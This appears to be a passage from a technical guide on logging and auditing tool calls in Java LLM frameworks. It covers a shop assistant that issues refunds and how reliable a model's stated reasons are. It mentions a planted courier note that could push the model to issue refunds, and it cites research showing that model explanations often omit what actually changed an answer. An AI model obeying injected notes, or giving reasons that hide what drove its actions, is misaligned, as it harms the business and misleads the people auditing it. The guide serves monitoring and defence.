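Embabel's *Working with Callbacks (Interceptors)* distinguishes inspectors, which only observe the tool loop, from transformers, which change the data in it. A `ToolLoopInspector` can run code before and after each model call, after each tool result and at the end of each round. The simpler `ToolCallInspector` runs before and after each tool call, including failed ones, and also works when the application streams its answer. The developer adds it to the prompt runner:

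```java
context.ai().withDefaultLlm()
    .withToolObject(orderQueries)
    .withToolCallInspectors(auditInspector)
    .createObject(prompt, ParcelReply.class);
```

The inspector logs nothing for an action without this line, which is another reason to write the refund record in the refund method. The permission check can't go in an inspector because inspectors can't block a call.

A transformer can remove a customer's address from a tool result before the model receives it. The address may still appear in the logs if an inspector receives the original result. Developers can check this by running a test with an invented address and searching the logs for it.

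Across the whole application, Embabel emits an `LlmInvocationEvent` after each model call, with the model, provider, token count and cost. The observability module records the name, status and duration of every tool call, and it adds the run's ID to ordinary log lines so that staff can match them to the trace. Traces alone make poor audit records because a team may export only a sample of them, and Embabel cuts off values at 4,000 characters by default.

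Embabel can also collect statistics for each tool. Embabel's *toolsStats*, an API page for the old version 0.1.1, describes them as a map with one entry per tool. A sudden rise in refund calls after a release would be worth investigating even if every refund passed its checks.

Tzolov explains that an advisor inside Spring AI 2.0's tool loop can observe every tool call. But the advisor receives a tool's result only when the loop prepares the next model request. If the application crashes after a tool pays a refund but before that request, the advisor never records the refund.

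According to Spring AI Community's *AI Agent Observability Architecture*, Spring AI's built-in observability already covers token counts and response times, but when debugging an agent it is more important to know which tool ran with which arguments and which MCP server handled the call.

### The model's stated reasons

A record of a refund call doesn't explain why the model chose that tool. Embabel can capture an explanation that the model writes itself. Baeldung, a site with Java tutorials, demonstrates this with a system message that tells the model to write a block of text before each tool call. The block gives the reason for choosing the tool, the information the model expects and a confidence value. The application calls `thinking()` on the prompt runner and receives these blocks together with the finished object:

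```java
ThinkingResponse<SupportReply> response = context.ai()
    .withDefaultLlm()
    .withToolObject(orderQueries)
    .thinking()
    .createObject(prompt, SupportReply.class);
```

Some models also reason internally before they answer. Embabel 1.5.5-SNAPSHOT doesn't yet extract that reasoning for OpenAI or Ollama models, so developers using those providers have to ask for explanations in the prompt.

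Spring AI instead adds an argument such as `innerThought` to the tool's input schema. The model writes its explanation there, and Spring AI removes the argument before the method runs. The explanation is easier to store and search because it has a fixed field. Embabel's approach needs no schema change and works with other frameworks, but the model may leave out a block or format it differently.

In Baeldung's example, a model has to find parking for someone with a meeting in Manhattan. It searches for free street parking and for metered parking, and explains both calls in terms of price and availability. The system message tells the model to call at least two tools, but the model doesn't mention this in either explanation. This rule may have caused the second call. Removing the rule and repeating the runs would show whether the model still makes both calls.

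Baeldung's system message describes tools as a way to gather information, although one of the three tools reserves a garage. The rule that the model must call at least two tools would be dangerous in the shop. If the shop offered only `lookUpOrder` and `issueRefund`, the model could follow the rule by issuing a refund.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how complete such explanations are. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The results show that a plausible explanation can omit something that changed the outcome. They don't establish how often current models leave out the real reason for a tool call, because both models are now old and the questions involved no tools.

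The shop can run a similar test on its own assistant by running the same request on the order with and without the malicious courier's note. If the model requests a refund only when the note is present but gives good customer service as the reason, its explanation omits the note's influence.

Stated reasons can still help a developer find a problem. If several explanations for wrong refunds mention "unhappy customers", the tool's description may be too broad. But a stated reason shouldn't count as evidence that a refund was justified. A confidence value of 0.9 is also text that the model wrote, so the shop can use its model tests to check how often calls marked 0.9 are correct. Asking for reasons changes the prompt or the schema, so those tests should use the same setting as production.
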